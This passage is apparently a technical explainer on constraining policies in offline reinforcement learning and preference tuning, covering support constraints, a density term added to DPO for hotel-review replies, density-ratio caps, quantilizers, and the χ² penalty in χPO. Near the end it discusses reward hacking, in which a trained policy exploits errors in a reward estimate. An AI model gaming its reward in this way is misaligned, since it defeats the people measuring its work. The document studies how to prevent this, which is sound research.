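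The equal bonus makes OSC sensitive to errors near the threshold, where a slightly wrong density estimate can add or remove the whole bonus. OSC did poorly in many environments when a VAE replaced the diffusion model. The bonus is also finite, so a large enough reward error can outweigh it. In the example with the mistaken reward of 8, λ = 5 gives C a score of only 7, so the policy would still choose the unsupported response. Excluding that response would take a λ above 6. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that small values of λ performed poorly, while larger ones all did about equally well. They also found that ε had to be moderate, because the policy could take actions with unreliable values when ε was too low, and the best actions could fall outside the support when it was too high.

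Another approach removes the effect of frequency by reweighting the data. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes InAC, which imitates logged actions with weight exp(A(s, a)/α) / π_β(a|s). A(s, a) is the action's advantage over the policy's average in that state, and α sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. Dividing by π_β(a|s) cancels the behaviour policy's action frequencies, so the learned policy is proportional to exp(A/α) on logged actions and zero elsewhere. In the example with α = 1, this is the same policy that an entropy bonus alone would produce, and it chooses C 67% of the time. However, each logged example of C must count about 259 times as much as each example of A, so a few wrong records for C could change the policy a great deal.

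### ReDS: data that vary more in some states than in others

All these methods use one setting for every state. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that this suits real data badly, because people's behaviour varies much more in some situations than in others. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a motorway in very different ways, some of them dangerous. A learned policy should follow the data closely at the light and pick out the best behaviour when merging.

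They show the problem in a simulated maze of narrow hallways and wide rooms. The behaviour policy always moves towards the goal in the hallways but usually moves away from it in the rooms. Under a strong distribution constraint, the learned policy copied the bad moves and got stuck in the rooms. Under a weak constraint, it hit the hallway walls. It did not reach the goal under any setting they tried.

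Their method, ReDS (short for reweighting distribution constraints to support), modifies CQL. Ordinary CQL lowers the estimated values of actions that the policy takes and raises the values of logged actions, including common but bad ones. ReDS trains an additional distribution ρ on the logged actions, with weights exp(−A/τ), so that ρ picks out actions that are common in the data but worse than average. (The constant τ sets how strongly it favours them.) The term that ReDS minimises alongside the usual error in the value estimates is

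½ E_π[Q] + ½ E_ρ[Q] − E_data[Q].

The middle part lowers the values of common bad actions, while the first part still lowers the values of actions outside the data. With this change, the agent reached the goal in 80% of attempts. Singh and colleagues call the result an approximate support constraint. Their analysis shows that the objective still contains a divergence from the behaviour policy, which a second term counteracts where the data vary widely.

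On new AntMaze datasets with very uneven variability, ReDS scored 73 in the medium maze and 53 in the large one, compared with 55 and 42 for CQL. On less uneven datasets, ReDS scored 74 to CQL's 73 in the medium maze, but 45 to CQL's 50 in the large one. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up an object and places it in a tray, ReDS succeeded 15.1% of the time, CQL 6.5%, and the behaviour policy 4%. The gains therefore appeared mostly where the argument implies they should. However, the maze results come from only three runs per method, and in both the maze and robot tests Singh and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by testing checkpoints in the environment. ReDS also needs extra compute to train ρ.

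BEAR scored zero on all four maze datasets. It used settings from the corresponding D4RL tasks, so better tuning might have helped, but the result shows that aiming for a support constraint is not enough by itself. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that well-tuned distribution constraints often do well on D4RL, which they attribute to the standard datasets varying much less across states. The divergence between a fixed CQL policy and the behaviour policy had a standard deviation across states of 2 in the standard mazes, and of 9 and 18 in the new ones.

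### When the rare response is overrated

A support constraint does nothing about wrong estimates for the actions it permits. Suppose that C's estimated reward is 2 but its true reward is −1, and that the other estimates are correct:

| Policy | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| KL optimum, β = 1 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Support constraint, ε = 0.01 (always C) | 2 | −1 |
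| Support constraint, ε = 0.05 (always B) | 1 | 1 |
| Support constraint, ε = 0.50 (always A) | 0 | 0 |

With ε = 0.01, the policy that looked best is much worse than the reference model. The KL-optimal policy still improves on the reference model, because it chooses C only 9% of the time. A support constraint excludes unseen actions, but it does not protect against errors on actions that the data barely cover. These errors are also the most likely, since C would appear only about twice in a log of 100 responses from the reference model.

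A smaller error in the estimate can also do harm, because always giving C is worse than the KL optimum whenever C's true reward is below about 0.52. But if C's reward is known to be either 2 or −1, always giving C is better on average unless the chance of −1 exceeds about 49%. The argument for the KL penalty here depends on how likely the estimate is to be badly wrong, and on how much worse a large loss is than a missed gain.

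### Higher thresholds and uncertainty penalties

The simplest remedy is to raise ε. At ε = 0.05, the policy always gives B and earns 1, which in this example beats the KL optimum whether or not C is overrated. But if C really is worth 2, the policy loses half of the available reward, because the higher threshold excludes the kind of rare, good response that the support constraint was meant to allow. A fixed threshold also does not adjust for the amount of data. With ε = 0.01, an action just above the threshold appears about once in 100 logged responses and 10,000 times in a million.

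An uncertainty penalty does depend on the amount of evidence. Suppose the recorded rewards for each response have a standard deviation of 1 around their true average. In a log of 70 As, 28 Bs and 2 Cs, the standard errors of the average rewards are about 0.12, 0.19 and 0.71. Subtracting two standard errors from the estimates leaves −0.24 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.59 for C, so the policy narrowly favours B. With 10,000 responses in the same proportions, the standard errors are a tenth as large, and the policy favours C, which scores 1.86 to B's 0.96.

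While data are scarce, this penalty has the same drawback as a higher threshold, since the policy gives up C even if C is good. It also protects only against random error. If all the records overstate C's reward for the same reason, such as a faulty sensor or a mistake that all the labellers share, collecting more records shrinks the penalty but does not correct the error.

Such counts are rarely available with neural networks, so methods usually use disagreement between several Q-functions instead. BCQ trains two and gives more weight to the lower estimate, so disagreement lowers the combined value. However, two networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. EDAC, which uses a larger and deliberately varied set of Q-functions, scored zero on all four of Singh and colleagues' maze datasets, again with settings from D4RL.

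The most reliable way to find out whether C is good is to try it. After offline training, Wu and colleagues trained SPOT's agents online in the mazes for a million steps while reducing λ to a fifth of its original value. The AntMaze total rose from 368 to 569. But this is online training, and outside a simulator, trying an action whose value was overestimated has real consequences.

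## Adding an estimated data density to DPO

Wang and Ge added the density-based support constraint to DPO to train a model that answers hotel reviews. They wanted a looser constraint because some of the managers' replies in their training data were sarcastic or hostile, and a model that stays close to such data may learn to be rude to guests. Their method adds a log-density term like the one in Wu and colleagues' SPOT, but it keeps the DPO loss and therefore the reference model.

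### The diagnosis and the objective

Wang and Ge treat the reference model as an estimate of the behaviour policy. They argue that the KL penalty behind DPO keeps the trained policy too close to mediocre behaviour in the data, and they propose a support constraint to relax this restriction.

Their remedy leaves DPO as it is and adds a second term. If J_DPO is the DPO loss with its sign reversed, the new objective to maximise is

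J_DPO(π) + λ · E_{y∼π}[ log p_ψ(y|x) ].

Here p_ψ is a separate model of the managers' replies with parameters ψ, and λ is the weight of the new term. The average is over replies the policy itself writes to the reviews in the dataset. Wang and Ge call the new term the conservatism-relaxing term. They argue that DPO alone confines the policy to a narrow region around the reference model, and that the new term encourages the policy to use the wider region that the data support.

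Like SPOT's penalty, the term has no threshold and always favours the more common of two replies. Gao and colleagues point out that a small error in the density changes such a gradual term only slightly, which is an advantage over their own all-or-nothing bonus.

### How the density model scores a reply

Wang and Ge estimate p_ψ with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), the kind of network that BCQ and SPOT use to model logged actions. It assumes that a hidden variable z helps to determine each reply. The exact probability of a reply would require an average over all values of z, which is too expensive, so training maximises a lower bound:

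log p_ψ(y|x) ≥ E_q[ log p_ψ(y|x, z) ] − KL( q(z|x, y) ‖ p_ψ(z|x) ).

The distribution q estimates z from the finished reply. The first term measures how well the network reconstructs the reply using z. The second subtracts the information that z carries about the reply beyond what the prompt predicts.

Since a reply is a sequence of tokens, Wang and Ge give each token y_t its own hidden variable z_t. The bound then becomes a sum over tokens:

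L(x, y) = Σ_t { E_q[ log p_ψ(y_t | y_<t, z_t, x) ] − KL( q(z_t | y, x) ‖ p_ψ(z_t | y_<t, x) ) },

where y_<t means the tokens before y_t. The network is a transformer, the architecture on which most language models run. One part of it reads the prompt and the preceding tokens and predicts a bell-curve distribution for z_t. Another reads the whole reply and produces q. A small additional network then predicts the token from the first part's output and a value of z_t drawn from q. Wang and Ge do not make z_t depend directly on earlier hidden variables, so the network can process all the tokens in parallel.

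For example, suppose the network, given z_t, assigns the correct token a probability of 0.8, and the KL term is 0.5. The token then contributes log 0.8 − 0.5 ≈ −0.72, as if its probability were about 0.49. A reply of 200 such tokens would score about −145.

Wang and Ge estimate log p_ψ using L, which is a lower bound on it. The gap between the two varies from reply to reply, so a low value of L can mean either that a reply is improbable or that the bound is loose for that reply.

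A manager's reply often mentions things that the review does not, such as the number of smoke alarms in a suite, and a model that learns to imitate these replies will learn to invent such details. Wang and Ge therefore had GPT-4 extract these facts from each reply and add them to the training prompt. At test time the prompt contains only an instruction and the review.

### Training on the policy's own replies

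The density term requires the policy to write a reply, and a choice among tokens has no ordinary derivative. Wang and Ge therefore use REINFORCE, a 1992 method from reinforcement learning, which relies on the identity

∇ E_{y∼π}[ L(x, y) ] = E_{y∼π}[ L(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ].

The right-hand side needs only sampled replies, their scores, and the gradient of the policy's own log-probability.

After the supervised fine-tuning that produces the reference model, Wang and Ge train the CVAE and sort the preference pairs by π_ref(y_w|x) − π_ref(y_l|x), from largest to smallest, so that training starts with the pairs they consider easiest. For each batch, the policy also generates one new reply to each prompt, and the CVAE scores it. The update combines the DPO gradient on the preference pairs with the density gradient weighted by λ. Training is still offline because nobody judges the new replies.

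L is never positive, so each density update lowers the probability of the reply just sampled from the policy, and lowers it more if the reply has a low density. Averaged over many samples, the part common to all replies cancels, and probability moves towards replies with higher density. But one sample per prompt gives a noisy estimate of this average. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score, which the published algorithm does not do.

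The noise could matter a great deal, because a reply that scores −145 has its gradient multiplied by −145λ, while DPO's initial multiplier on a pair is β/2, or 0.05 at β = 0.1. The two multipliers are equal in size only when λ is about 0.0003.

Wang and Ge report neither λ nor β. In practice, β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1 (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*), but λ has no comparable convention.

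Wang and Ge do report that preference training made three passes through the data in batches of 16, with a learning rate one hundredth of that used in supervised fine-tuning. If there was roughly one pair for each of the 1,200 training reviews, the policy was updated only about 225 times. The short training may have limited how far the policy moved more than the KL constraint did.

### The hotel experiment

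The data came from a public collection of 500,000 TripAdvisor reviews with managers' replies. For negative reviews (fewer than three stars out of five), Wang and Ge sorted the replies by length, up to 400 words. Llama-2-70B-Chat, which they also fine-tuned, scored each reply for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. They removed replies with low scores and kept the 1,000 longest that remained, then added 200 random positive reviews. The test set had 2,000 negative and 1,000 positive reviews, chosen at random.

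Their automatic measure was BERTScore, which compares a generated reply with the manager's actual reply to the same review. The BERT network represents each token as a vector that reflects its meaning in context. Precision (P) is the average similarity of each generated token to its closest match in the manager's reply. Recall (R) is the average similarity of each token in the manager's reply to its closest match in the generated reply, and F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). Wang and Ge rescaled the scores so that unrelated texts score near 0 and identical texts score 1.

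They removed one component of the system at a time. The table gives F1 for each version and for two of the methods they compared:

| Version | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.2087 | 0.3864 |
| Without the density term | 0.1773 | 0.3434 |
| Without the easy-to-hard ordering | 0.1860 | 0.3442 |
| Without the constructed preference pairs | 0.1717 | 0.3360 |
| Without the extracted facts | 0.1236 | 0.3530 |
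| DPO with the constructed pairs | 0.1646 | 0.2825 |
| GPT-4 | 0.1784 | 0.2850 |

Removing the density term lowered F1 by 15% on negative reviews and 11% on positive ones. Both differences were significant at the 1% level, but Wang and Ge report no repeated training runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. On positive reviews, recall fell from 0.3205 to 0.2549 and precision only from 0.4540 to 0.4349, so the term mainly helped the model cover more of what the managers had written.

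Some of the negative reviews complained only about unfair outcomes, such as getting less than the guest had paid for. Removing the term lowered F1 on these reviews from 0.2182 to 0.1834, a slightly larger drop than on any other kind of negative review. Wang and Ge had built no preference pairs for these reviews, because earlier research did not establish which replies work best. The term therefore helped even without comparisons for that kind of complaint, which suggests that it made replies more like the managers' in general.

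Wang and Ge also trained the full system on the newer Llama-3.1-70B model, where F1 rose to 0.2273 on negative reviews and 0.4012 on positive ones. They did not repeat the test without the density term on this model.

In the paper's most striking result, three human evaluators compared the full system with GPT-4 on 200 negative reviews. On average, they preferred the full system 71.8% of the time and GPT-4 7.2% of the time. This result does not show how much the density term contributed, because the comparison tests all four components together and GPT-4, unlike the full system, was not trained on managers' replies.

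### Defensive replies

Wang and Ge illustrate the density term with two test reviews. For each, they found the most similar training review and read the manager's reply to it. They then compared the system's replies with and without the term.

In the first case, a guest had booked a room for its "unsurpassed views" and found that it overlooked a small garden. The manager in the most similar training example had answered a complaint with sarcasm, accusing the guest of inventing an excuse to leave early. Without the density term, the system's reply was similarly combative. It challenged the guest to find the misleading description on the hotel's website and ended "therefore we don't understand your problem". With the term, it apologised and offered a room with a lake view next time. (It also blamed a booking agent whom the guest had never mentioned.)

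The second guest complained that a student residence in Oxford was not a proper hotel. In the training example, a hostel manager had accused a guest of insulting the staff in Spanish and trying to get a free breakfast for someone not staying there. Without the term, the system replied that the Oxford guest had "slipped through our normally very efficient quality control" and that his expectations were unrealistic. With the term, it said he had raised some valid points and explained how guests with limited mobility could ask for a more suitable room.

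Wang and Ge conclude that the relaxed constraint lets the model outperform poor training data. But the density model was also trained on managers' replies, after the filter had removed many of the dismissive ones. Hostile replies were presumably a minority of those that remained. If so, favouring common replies more strongly would also have made the system more polite. The two examples fit that explanation at least as well as they fit relaxation, and because they were selected, they cannot show how often the system became less defensive.

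### Does the term relax the constraint?

The following derivation tests the claim using Wang and Ge's equations, but is not in their paper. Let π₁ be the policy that maximises J_DPO alone, and π₂ the policy that maximises the sum of J_DPO and the density term, assuming that both exist. By definition, π₁ scores at least as high as π₂ on J_DPO. If π₁ also had a higher average log-density, it would score higher than π₂ on the sum, which contradicts the definition of π₂. The density term therefore cannot lower the average log-density of the optimal policy's replies. This holds for every positive λ, whether or not DPO enforces a KL penalty.

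To see how large the effect can be, we can replace J_DPO with the KL-penalised objective from which DPO derives. Wang and Ge make the same substitution in their theorem about the method. For one prompt, the objective becomes

E_π[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ E_π[ log p_ψ(y) ].

Like the reward, the log-density enters as an average over the policy's responses, so the two combine into a single reward r(y) + λ log p_ψ(y). The earlier formula for the KL-optimal policy then gives

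π(y) = π_ref(y) · p_ψ(y)^(λ/β) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The new factor multiplies the old optimum and leaves the reference model's factor in place. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves a similar result for policies with KL penalties towards several reference models, where the optimum is proportional to a weighted product of the reference models' probabilities, multiplied by the exponential of the scaled reward. In both cases, a response with extremely low probability under either model needs a very high reward, or a high probability under the other model, to become common.

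In the hotel experiment, the reference model and the density model both estimate how managers reply. If they agree exactly, the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(1+λ/β) · exp(r(y)/β). The reward advantage that a response N times rarer than another needs to become equally probable then rises from β log N to (β + λ) log N. For the three-response example with β = 1:

| λ | A | B | C | Average estimated reward |
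|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (KL penalty alone) | 0.435 | 0.473 | 0.092 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.464 | 0.069 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.580 | 0.399 | 0.021 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.694 | 0.302 | 0.004 | 0.31 |

At λ = 1, the average reward is slightly below the reference model's 0.32, and C, the best response, is about a fifth as common as it was before training. The policy has hardly changed, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.01.

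Slocum and colleagues derive the same form of optimum by weighting the two parts of the KL penalty separately. With weight α on the policy's entropy and β on its average log-probability under the reference model, the optimum is proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · exp(r/α). Wang and Ge's addition raises the log-probability weight to β + λ and leaves the entropy weight at β. Slocum and colleagues instead raise the relative weight on entropy, because they want more varied text. A DPO model they asked for short stories about a doctor often reused the same name. Doubling the entropy weight relative to the log-probability weight made the stories more varied and harmed the writing much less than raising the sampling temperature did. If this result carries over to hotel replies, Wang and Ge's term should make those replies more uniform.

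The size of the effect depends on β and λ, which Wang and Ge do not report. At β = 0.1, the KL optimum gives C almost every time, for an average reward of nearly 2. With λ = 0.1 the average is still 1.99, but with λ = 1 it falls to 0.48. These figures are exact only for the KL-penalised objective. DPO's loss is on a different scale, so the same λ can have a stronger or weaker effect in real training.

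### Adding to the KL penalty or replacing it

SPOT relaxes the constraint because it uses the density term without a KL penalty. If Wang and Ge had also omitted the KL penalty, their objective would be the average of r(y) + λ log p_ψ(y). With p_ψ = π_ref and λ = 1, the best policy would then always give B and earn a reward of 1. Under the KL penalty alone, the best policy earns 0.66, and adding the density term to that penalty tightens the constraint and lowers the reward to 0.31.

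Adding the density term at λ = 1 is more restrictive than adding a second full KL penalty of the same strength, which would include an entropy part that the density term lacks. Two KL penalties with β = 1 are equivalent to one with β = 2, which gives an average reward of 0.47.

Replacing the KL penalty would also rule out the DPO loss, at least as usually derived. DPO can infer rewards from the optimal policy's probabilities because, under the KL penalty, that policy gives every possible response some probability. Without entropy in the objective, the optimal policy gives a single response with probability 1, so DPO could not infer the rewards of the others. Developers would need a separate reward model and reinforcement learning.

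### Why the term might still help

Wang and Ge could reply that DPO in practice does not enforce the KL penalty from its derivation, so the policy can drift away from the data. The density term applies to whatever the policy generates, so it can counteract this drift.

The one-parameter example with the repetitive response D shows how much this could help. If the data contain a single comparison, which C wins, DPO keeps raising θ until D has nearly all the probability and the average true reward approaches zero. With β = 1, λ = 0.1 and p_ψ = π_ref, the density term stops θ at about 1. D then has about 8% of the probability, and the average true reward is about 0.6, nearly twice the reference model's. This large benefit comes from adding restraint where DPO had too little, so it would be a reason to use the term but not evidence that the term relaxes an overly tight constraint.

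The density model may also differ from the reference model. The reference model started as a general chat model and may keep some of that model's tendencies after fine-tuning, while the CVAE learned specifically to model managers' replies. Suppose p_ψ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With λ = β = 1, the average reward rises to 0.85, compared with 0.66 under the KL penalty alone. Here the density term does weaken the reference model's constraint on C, because C is common under the density model. However, the policy is then moving closer to one estimate of the data as it moves away from another.

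A third possibility is that the policy improved because it was trained on its own replies. The DPO term uses text by managers and GPT-4, so it never directly corrects the policy's own mistakes, such as repeating a sentence or ending abruptly. The density term does, since replies with these mistakes should score badly. Another score that penalises them might have worked equally well, in which case the improvement would be weak evidence about the effect of support constraints.

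### Why BERTScore cannot settle the question

The density term trains the policy to write replies that are probable under a model of managers' replies, and BERTScore measures similarity to managers' replies. Strengthening the term should therefore raise the score even if the replies are no better. A model that reproduced every manager's reply exactly, including the hostile ones, would get a perfect score, while one that wrote better replies than the managers might score lower.

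Wang and Ge's evaluations show that this concern is real. On positive reviews, their evaluators preferred the full system's reply 50.0% of the time and the manager's 38.7% of the time. They also favoured the system on negative reviews. Exact copies of the managers' replies would therefore have scored 1 on BERTScore, even though evaluators preferred the system's replies more often.

The size of a BERTScore advantage is also a poor guide to human preference. The full system's F1 was 0.101 higher than GPT-4's on positive reviews and 0.030 higher on negative ones, but human evaluators favoured it by much less on positive reviews than on negative ones. On positive reviews, they preferred the full system 32.0% of the time and GPT-4 22.7%, and the rest were ties.

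Wang and Ge chose BERTScore partly because language models that act as judges tend to favour their own writing and are sensitive to the order of the answers. They decided against using GPT-4 as a judge because it was one of the competitors. Self-preference would not be a concern in comparing their system with and without the density term, because GPT-4 would have written neither reply. Presenting each pair in both orders could reduce the effect of answer order.

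Human evaluators could also make this comparison, which is the most important missing result. It would show whether the term improves replies, but not whether it relaxes the constraint. To test the latter, Wang and Ge would need to measure each policy's KL divergence from the reference model on its own replies, and the average log-probability of those replies under both the reference model and the density model. If the term relaxes the constraint, the divergence should be larger with the term than without it. If the term works mainly by pulling replies towards the centre of the data, their average log-probability under the density model should rise and their variety should probably fall.

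A few more training runs would help separate the possible explanations. One could lower β without adding a density term, which is the simplest way to relax DPO. Another could replace log p_ψ with log π_ref while still training the policy on its own replies, which would show whether the separate density model contributes anything. Each run would need several random seeds and reported values of β and λ. Counting the hostile replies across all 2,000 negative test reviews would show whether the two examples are typical.

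## Penalties between matching the reference and staying in its support

A support constraint lets a policy give C every time, which does great harm if C is overrated. The KL penalty keeps C rare, but it also limits how far the policy can shift towards B, even though B is already common. Intermediate methods set the limit on each response according to its reference probability, so a policy can shift heavily towards common responses but only a little towards rare ones.

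### A cap on the density ratio

The simplest rule of this kind limits the density ratio π/π_ref, the same fraction that appears in the DPO loss:

π(y|x) ≤ M · π_ref(y|x) for every response y.

With M = 1, the policy must equal the reference model because both sets of probabilities sum to one. As M grows, the rule approaches a support constraint with a threshold of zero.

For any M in between, the policy with the highest average estimated reward gives the best response as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the total reaches one. This works because moving probability from a worse response to a better one always raises the average. With M = 10, C can have at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. B's cap of 2.8 is above the remaining 0.8, so B gets all of it and A gets nothing. The average estimated reward is 1.2, compared with 0.66 for the KL optimum at β = 1.

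The cap also limits harm that the reward estimate misses. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Then

E_π[c] = Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ M · Σ π_ref(y) c(y) = M · E_ref[c].

The policy's expected harm is at most M times the reference model's, even if nobody knows which responses are harmful. At M = 10, a response with a probability of one in a million under the reference model has a probability of at most one in 100,000 under the policy, however high its estimated reward. The same limit applies to groups of responses, so if garbled strings make up 0.1% of the reference model's output, they can make up at most 1% of the policy's.

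No weaker rule gives the same guarantee, because all of the cost might fall on the response with the highest ratio, and the policy's expected cost would then be exactly that ratio times the reference model's. A developer who knows only the reference model's average cost therefore has to cap the ratio at M to guarantee that the policy's expected cost stays within M times that average.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the same policy for AI agents in general and called such an agent a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. In the three-response example with q = 0.1, the top tenth is all of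 C (0.02) and part of B (0.08). Dividing by 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.2 for C and 0.8 for B, so a quantilizer with fraction q is the optimal policy under a cap of M = 1/q.

Best-of-N sampling comes close to this without any training. A response can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, which happens with probability at most N times its reference probability, so best-of-N always satisfies a cap of M = N. With N = 10, it returns C 18% of the time, B 79% and A 3%, for an average estimated reward of 1.15.

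The best value of M depends on how the rewards are distributed. *When to use quantilization* argues that quantilizing is best when some actions are fairly common and much better than typical ones, and that plain imitation is usually best otherwise. B is such a response. Raising M by one adds 0.32 to the average estimated reward until M reaches 3.3, when the model stops giving A. After that it adds only 0.02, because the extra probability for C comes from B. Suppose the reference model's expected hidden cost is 0.1, and a developer plans for the worst case of M times that amount. The best M is then 3.3. If the expected hidden cost were above 0.32, imitation would be best, and if it were below 0.02, the developer should raise M to 50, so that the model always gives C.

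The cap must apply to whole responses, because a cap of 1.1 on each token's ratio would still let a 200-token response become about 190 million times as likely. The cap is also hard to combine with DPO, which infers rewards from density ratios. Under the cap, most responses have a ratio of either M or zero, so two responses with very different rewards can have the same ratio.

### The χ² penalty

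A smoother alternative subtracts a multiple of the policy's average density ratio from its reward:

E_π[ r(y) ] − (β/2) · E_π[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ].

Apart from a constant, the second term is β times the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define it. Adding a little probability to a response changes the objective at the rate r(y) − β π(y)/π_ref(y). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response that the policy still gives. Calling the shared value ν,

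π(y) = π_ref(y) · max{ 0, (r(y) − ν)/β },

where ν makes the probabilities sum to one. If no response drops to zero, the ratio is simply 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the reference model's average reward.

In the example with β = 1, r̄ is 0.32, so the ratios for A, B and C are 0.68, 1.68 and 2.68. This gives probabilities of 0.476, 0.470 and 0.054, and an average estimated reward of 0.58. The KL optimum at the same β multiplies C's probability by 4.6 instead of 2.7.

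The gap widens quickly with the reward, because the ratio grows linearly under the χ² penalty and exponentially under the KL penalty. If C's estimated reward rose from 2 to 4, the χ² optimum would produce C 9% of the time and the KL optimum 43%. The response with a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken reward of 8, which had a probability of about 70% under the KL penalty, would have a probability of about 0.00002 under the χ² penalty at β = 0.5.

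The χ² penalty is not stricter everywhere. The table compares the two penalties at β = 1, with the constant chosen so that both are zero for the reference model:

| Policy | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Always B | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| Always C | 3.91 | 24.5 |
| Always a one-in-a-million response | 13.8 | about 500,000 |

Compared with KL, χ² penalises a policy less for concentrating on a very common response and far more for concentrating on a rare one. Wang and Ge criticise the KL penalty as too conservative, while Huang and colleagues criticise it as too weak. Both can be right, because the penalty can be too strong for moves among common responses and too weak for moves towards rare ones.

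A comparison at equal β is also a little unfair, because developers tune β separately for each penalty. At β = 0.25, the χ² optimum gives B with probability 0.86 and C with probability 0.14, for an average estimated reward of 1.14. The KL optimum reaches about the same estimated reward, 1.10, at β = 0.5, but gives C twice as often. If C's true reward is −1, the χ² policy's true average reward is 0.72 and the KL policy's is 0.25, slightly below the reference model's 0.26.

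There is a statistical reason to penalise the average density ratio in particular. Let e(y) be the error in a response's estimated reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[ |e| ] ≤ √( E_π[π/π_ref] ) · √( E_ref[e²] ).

The second factor is the typical error on the reference model's responses, and comparisons of those responses can keep it small. The first factor limits how much larger the error can be on the policy's responses. It is 1.9 for a policy that always gives B and 7.1 for one that always gives C. If C is overrated by 3 and the other estimates are correct, the typical error is 0.42 under the reference model and 3 under the policy that always gives C, which is exactly the most the bound allows.

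### χPO: a different link function in DPO

Huang and colleagues built this penalty into DPO by changing one function. DPO takes the logarithm of each density ratio. Their method, χPO, minimises

−log σ( β φ( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β φ( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ), with φ(z) = z + log z.

It also clips the difference inside σ to a fixed range, so that extreme ratios cannot dominate.

The z in φ comes from the χ² penalty, and the logarithm comes from an added KL penalty. The KL penalty is needed because the pure χ² optimum can give a response a probability of exactly zero, as it does for A at β = 0.25, and a ratio of zero doesn't show how bad the response was. With the KL penalty, every probability is positive, so the derivation of DPO still works. χPO uses both penalties, and at β = 1 it is more cautious than either alone. Its optimum in the example has probabilities of 0.583, 0.378 and 0.039,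 with an average estimated reward of 0.46.

The new link function greatly reduces how far a preferred response's probability has to rise. Suppose labellers prefer y_w to y_l three times in four and β = 0.05. DPO's loss is lowest when the odds of y_w against y_l are about 3.5 billion times their reference value. χPO can reach its lowest loss when y_w becomes 20 times as likely as under the reference and y_l keeps its probability.

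This also reduces drift in the one-parameter example, where training on C and A shifts probability to the repetitive response D. With unlimited labels, χPO gives D less than 1% of the probability at β = 1 and 3% at β = 0.5, compared with 8.5% and 85% for DPO. However, χPO also changes the relative probability of C and A less. At β = 0.5, DPO makes C more likely than A, whereas χPO leaves A eight times as likely as C.

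The protection weakens if both compared responses become very rare. Both ratios are then near zero, φ is almost the same as the logarithm, and the loss behaves like DPO's. At β = 0.25, the policy with the lowest χPO loss gives D nearly all the time. Gradual training from the reference model would get stuck before reaching that policy, but the probability of D would already be about 41%.

Huang and colleagues use a small problem to show why tuning β may not fix DPO. In one version, the reference model gives a safe response half the time, each of two risky responses 5% of the time and a useless one 40% of the time. The safe response is worth 0.5, the useless one 0, one risky response 1 and the other 0. About one in eight datasets of ten comparisons contains neither risky response, so training may pick the wrong one. When it does, the DPO optimum has a true average reward of 0.03 at β = 0.1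 and at most 0.34 at any β, against 0.30 for the reference model. The χPO optimum has 0.36 at β = 0.1 and 0.37 at the best β.

The advantage is entirely in the bad case. When training happens to pick the right risky response, DPO earns 0.97 at β = 0.1 and χPO only 0.62. If the two cases are equally likely, both methods average about 0.5. Here χPO makes the outcome more predictable but not better on average. (Huang and colleagues also prove that χPO needs only enough data to cover the policy it has to match, and not every policy it might learn.)

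In their experiment, they trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts, with three runs per setting. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline. The table shows win rates in per cent:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

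χPO was much more robust to a low β and long training. But in the standard setting, one pass at β = 0.05, the difference of 0.7 points was well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1. Each method also had its best result in that setting, so the experiment does not show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO. At the same β, χPO also stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence, so part of its robustness may come simply from stronger restraint.

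The later tests by Nguyen and colleagues fit the same pattern, in which χPO prevents collapse but improves the best results only slightly.

### χ² against KL with a separate reward model

The strongest direct comparison of the two penalties comes from reinforcement learning. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a reward estimate that correlates with the true reward on the responses of a base policy, such as the reference model. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the estimate earns less true reward than the base policy. If ρ is the correlation and σ denotes the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy, they prove that

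(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (estimated gain)/σ_est − √( (1 − ρ²) · (E_π[π/π_ref] − 1) ) ].

Gains are measured relative to the base policy. The term under the root contains the χ² divergence, so a policy that raises the estimated reward enough without diverging much is certain to improve the true reward too. The penalty needs to be stronger when the correlation is weaker.

When C is worth −1 instead of 2, the correlation in the example is about 0.64. For the capped policy with M = 10, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.26, and the actual gain is 0.34. For the policy that always gives C, the bound is negative, and its true reward is 1.26 below the reference model's. Applying the theorem requires estimating ρ, which means measuring the true reward on at least some of the base policy's responses.

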